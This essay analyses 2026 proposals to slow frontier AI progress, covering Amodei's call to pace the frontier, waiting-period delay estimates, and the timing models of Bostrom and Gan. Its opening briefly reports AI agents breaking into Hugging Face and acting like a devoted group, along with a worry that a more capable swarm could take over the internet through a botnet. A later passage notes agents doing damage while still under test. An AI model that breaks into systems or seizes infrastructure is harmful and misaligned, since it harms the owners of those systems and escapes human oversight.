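In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted group, and he worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

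Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from current models, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

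Amodei's claim is about productivity, not the size of the field. It supports Christiano's suspicion that faster progress in 2023 did little harm. But Amodei has a reason to remember 2023 this way, because his company was building and selling models at the time. His account also leaves out policy. Governments paid more attention to AI safety in autumn 2023 than in the next two years, and officials could have used extra time then even if alignment researchers couldn't.

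The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei that companies needed to pace the frontier, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Neither Amodei nor Altman had signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed it, also supported Amodei. But President Trump refused to slow down because he wanted to keep America's lead over China, and Beijing called the appeal fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Company heads had moved towards a slowdown as AI became more capable, which fits the salience claim, but a global slowdown would need the consent of both governments, which had dismissed the idea.

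In November, Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposed a *waiting period* of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed a training run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The last column of the table converts the delays into safety work at the fifth level of the five-level example, where the field does 290 researcher-years of work a year.

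| Measure | Estimated delay | Extra researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait for every improved model | 3.5–5 months | 85–121 |
| 14-day wait throughout the final stretch | about 4 weeks | 22 |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | about 2 |

The first two delays are to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, and the third is to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks the third is a slight underestimate. Even so, it is far below the 33 researcher-years that a true six-week pause would add, because the company's other research continues while the training run waits. None of the measures gains close to a year.

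The longer waiting period does add time when it is probably most useful. Lifland estimates that it would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the later white-collar milestone by 3.5 to 5 months. That would add 1.5 to 3 months to the time between the two, when automated researchers could be helping with safety.

### Use the delay now or save it?

On one application of the salience claim, the quiet years had ended by 2026. Donors are giving far more, and Rodriguez reports that worry about the speed of AI crosses party lines. Losing a year now would be like losing the fourth or fifth level in the example, at 220 or 290 researcher-years, rather than the first, at 100. Someone who was relaxed about acceleration in 2018 for Christiano's reasons should then oppose it in 2026.

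The other way is to say that safety effort will be much larger and more useful just before AI becomes dangerous, so it would be better to save any delay for then. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend something close to this. They want the United States to prepare now for a slowdown that it might need if automated AI research brings serious risks. They don't want to slow AI without good reason, because it could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour.

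Saving delay for later makes sense only if the total amount of delay available is limited. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the next one, which would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A government that refuses to be overtaken therefore has about a year of delay to use, and any month it uses now won't be available later.

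An agreement with China could remove that limit. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's plan for a delay until 2040, in which the two countries would pause frontier research together for a couple of years. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. The United States would still have lost the months of its lead that it used during the pause, so his proposal is a bet that an early pause makes a deal more likely.

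thezvi presses Amodei on the same point. Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and that objection disappears if they pause too. thezvi wants him to say whether he would then support an indefinite pause, and suspects that he wouldn't.

Taken to its extreme, the case for saving time supports faster progress now if that leads to slower progress later. Christiano expected about half of each lost year to be regained later because parts of AI progress, such as training people, take time. But in 2026 AI systems are doing some of the researchers' work. If a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, skipping a year now could also shorten the later stages. Then no time is regained, and acceleration is harmful however valuable the later years are. Shortages of chips and electricity might still slow progress enough to return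 some of the time, but that is a weak reason to speed up when the people closest to the research report that the research is getting faster.

### What models of a pause assume about safety progress

The most developed case for moving quickly now is Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It counts only the interests of people who are alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In his simplest model with a choice of date, people can launch superintelligence whenever they like. If they launch it at time t, it kills everyone with probability

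p(t) = p₀e^(−rt)

Here p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime.

Under his formula, if the risk today is 50% and safety work cuts it by only 2% a year, people should launch immediately, because waiting gains almost nothing. With the same starting risk, they should wait about nine years if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, about four at 50%, and less than two at 90%. The waits are longest when safety progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

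Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change as AI develops. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, progress is moderate because researchers can't study the systems that will matter most. Once it exists, they can test it and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about a year after that. Then the easy problems run out, and progress falls back to its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before launching it.

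An example with invented rates shows why. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, and safety work cuts it by 10% a year before AGI and by another 72% in the first fifteen months after. If AGI takes five years, the final risk is 3.3%. If it takes one year, the final risk is 5.0%, but people get the benefits four years sooner. About 9.5% of them would have died in those four years, so the faster path is better for people alive today, though worse if the main goal is to avoid extinction.

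Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled that question. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he explained that he had planned a second analysis based on minimising extinction risk but had set it aside. A reply in the discussion, apparently his, adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. In a critical post, *full speed ahead*, Häggström still treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. His criticism is fair about the period before AGI, but it leaves out the pause that Bostrom wants afterwards.

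The salience claim depends most on the assumption that the burst of safety progress after AGI is equally large however quickly AGI arrives. If the field needs years to train the people who would do that work, faster progress makes the burst smaller. In the example, a younger field might only halve the risk after AGI. The faster path would then end with a 9% risk instead of 5.0% and lose most of its advantage.

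Amodei's view of current models raises a different problem for Bostrom's timing. If researchers can learn a great deal from these models, some of the rapid safety progress that Bostrom expects after AGI has already begun. Rushing to AGI would then cut short a productive period for safety research, and the best time to slow down might be earlier than Bostrom's analysis suggests.

In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. The risk also builds up throughout development, whereas in Bostrom's models AI can kill everyone only at the launch. Because a late pause can't reduce the risk from earlier months, Gan has the lab do safety research first. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts development a year late can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest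 for safety. Under cautious assumptions about how productive safety research is, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

That productivity is a guess, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. In a companion model of competing labs, Gan sets the productivity by assuming that a pause would bring the risk down to 40%, a figure the AI Futures Project estimated for a different policy.

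The break-ins of 2026 favour Gan's treatment of risk over Bostrom's, since AI agents did damage while companies were still testing them. But Gan's scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering, so it is little help in deciding whether to slow down before then. Neither model accounts for more people working on safety when AI looks more capable. If Bostrom's model did, safety progress would speed up during the years before AGI, and the best plan would be to hurry through the early part of that period and slow down towards its end.
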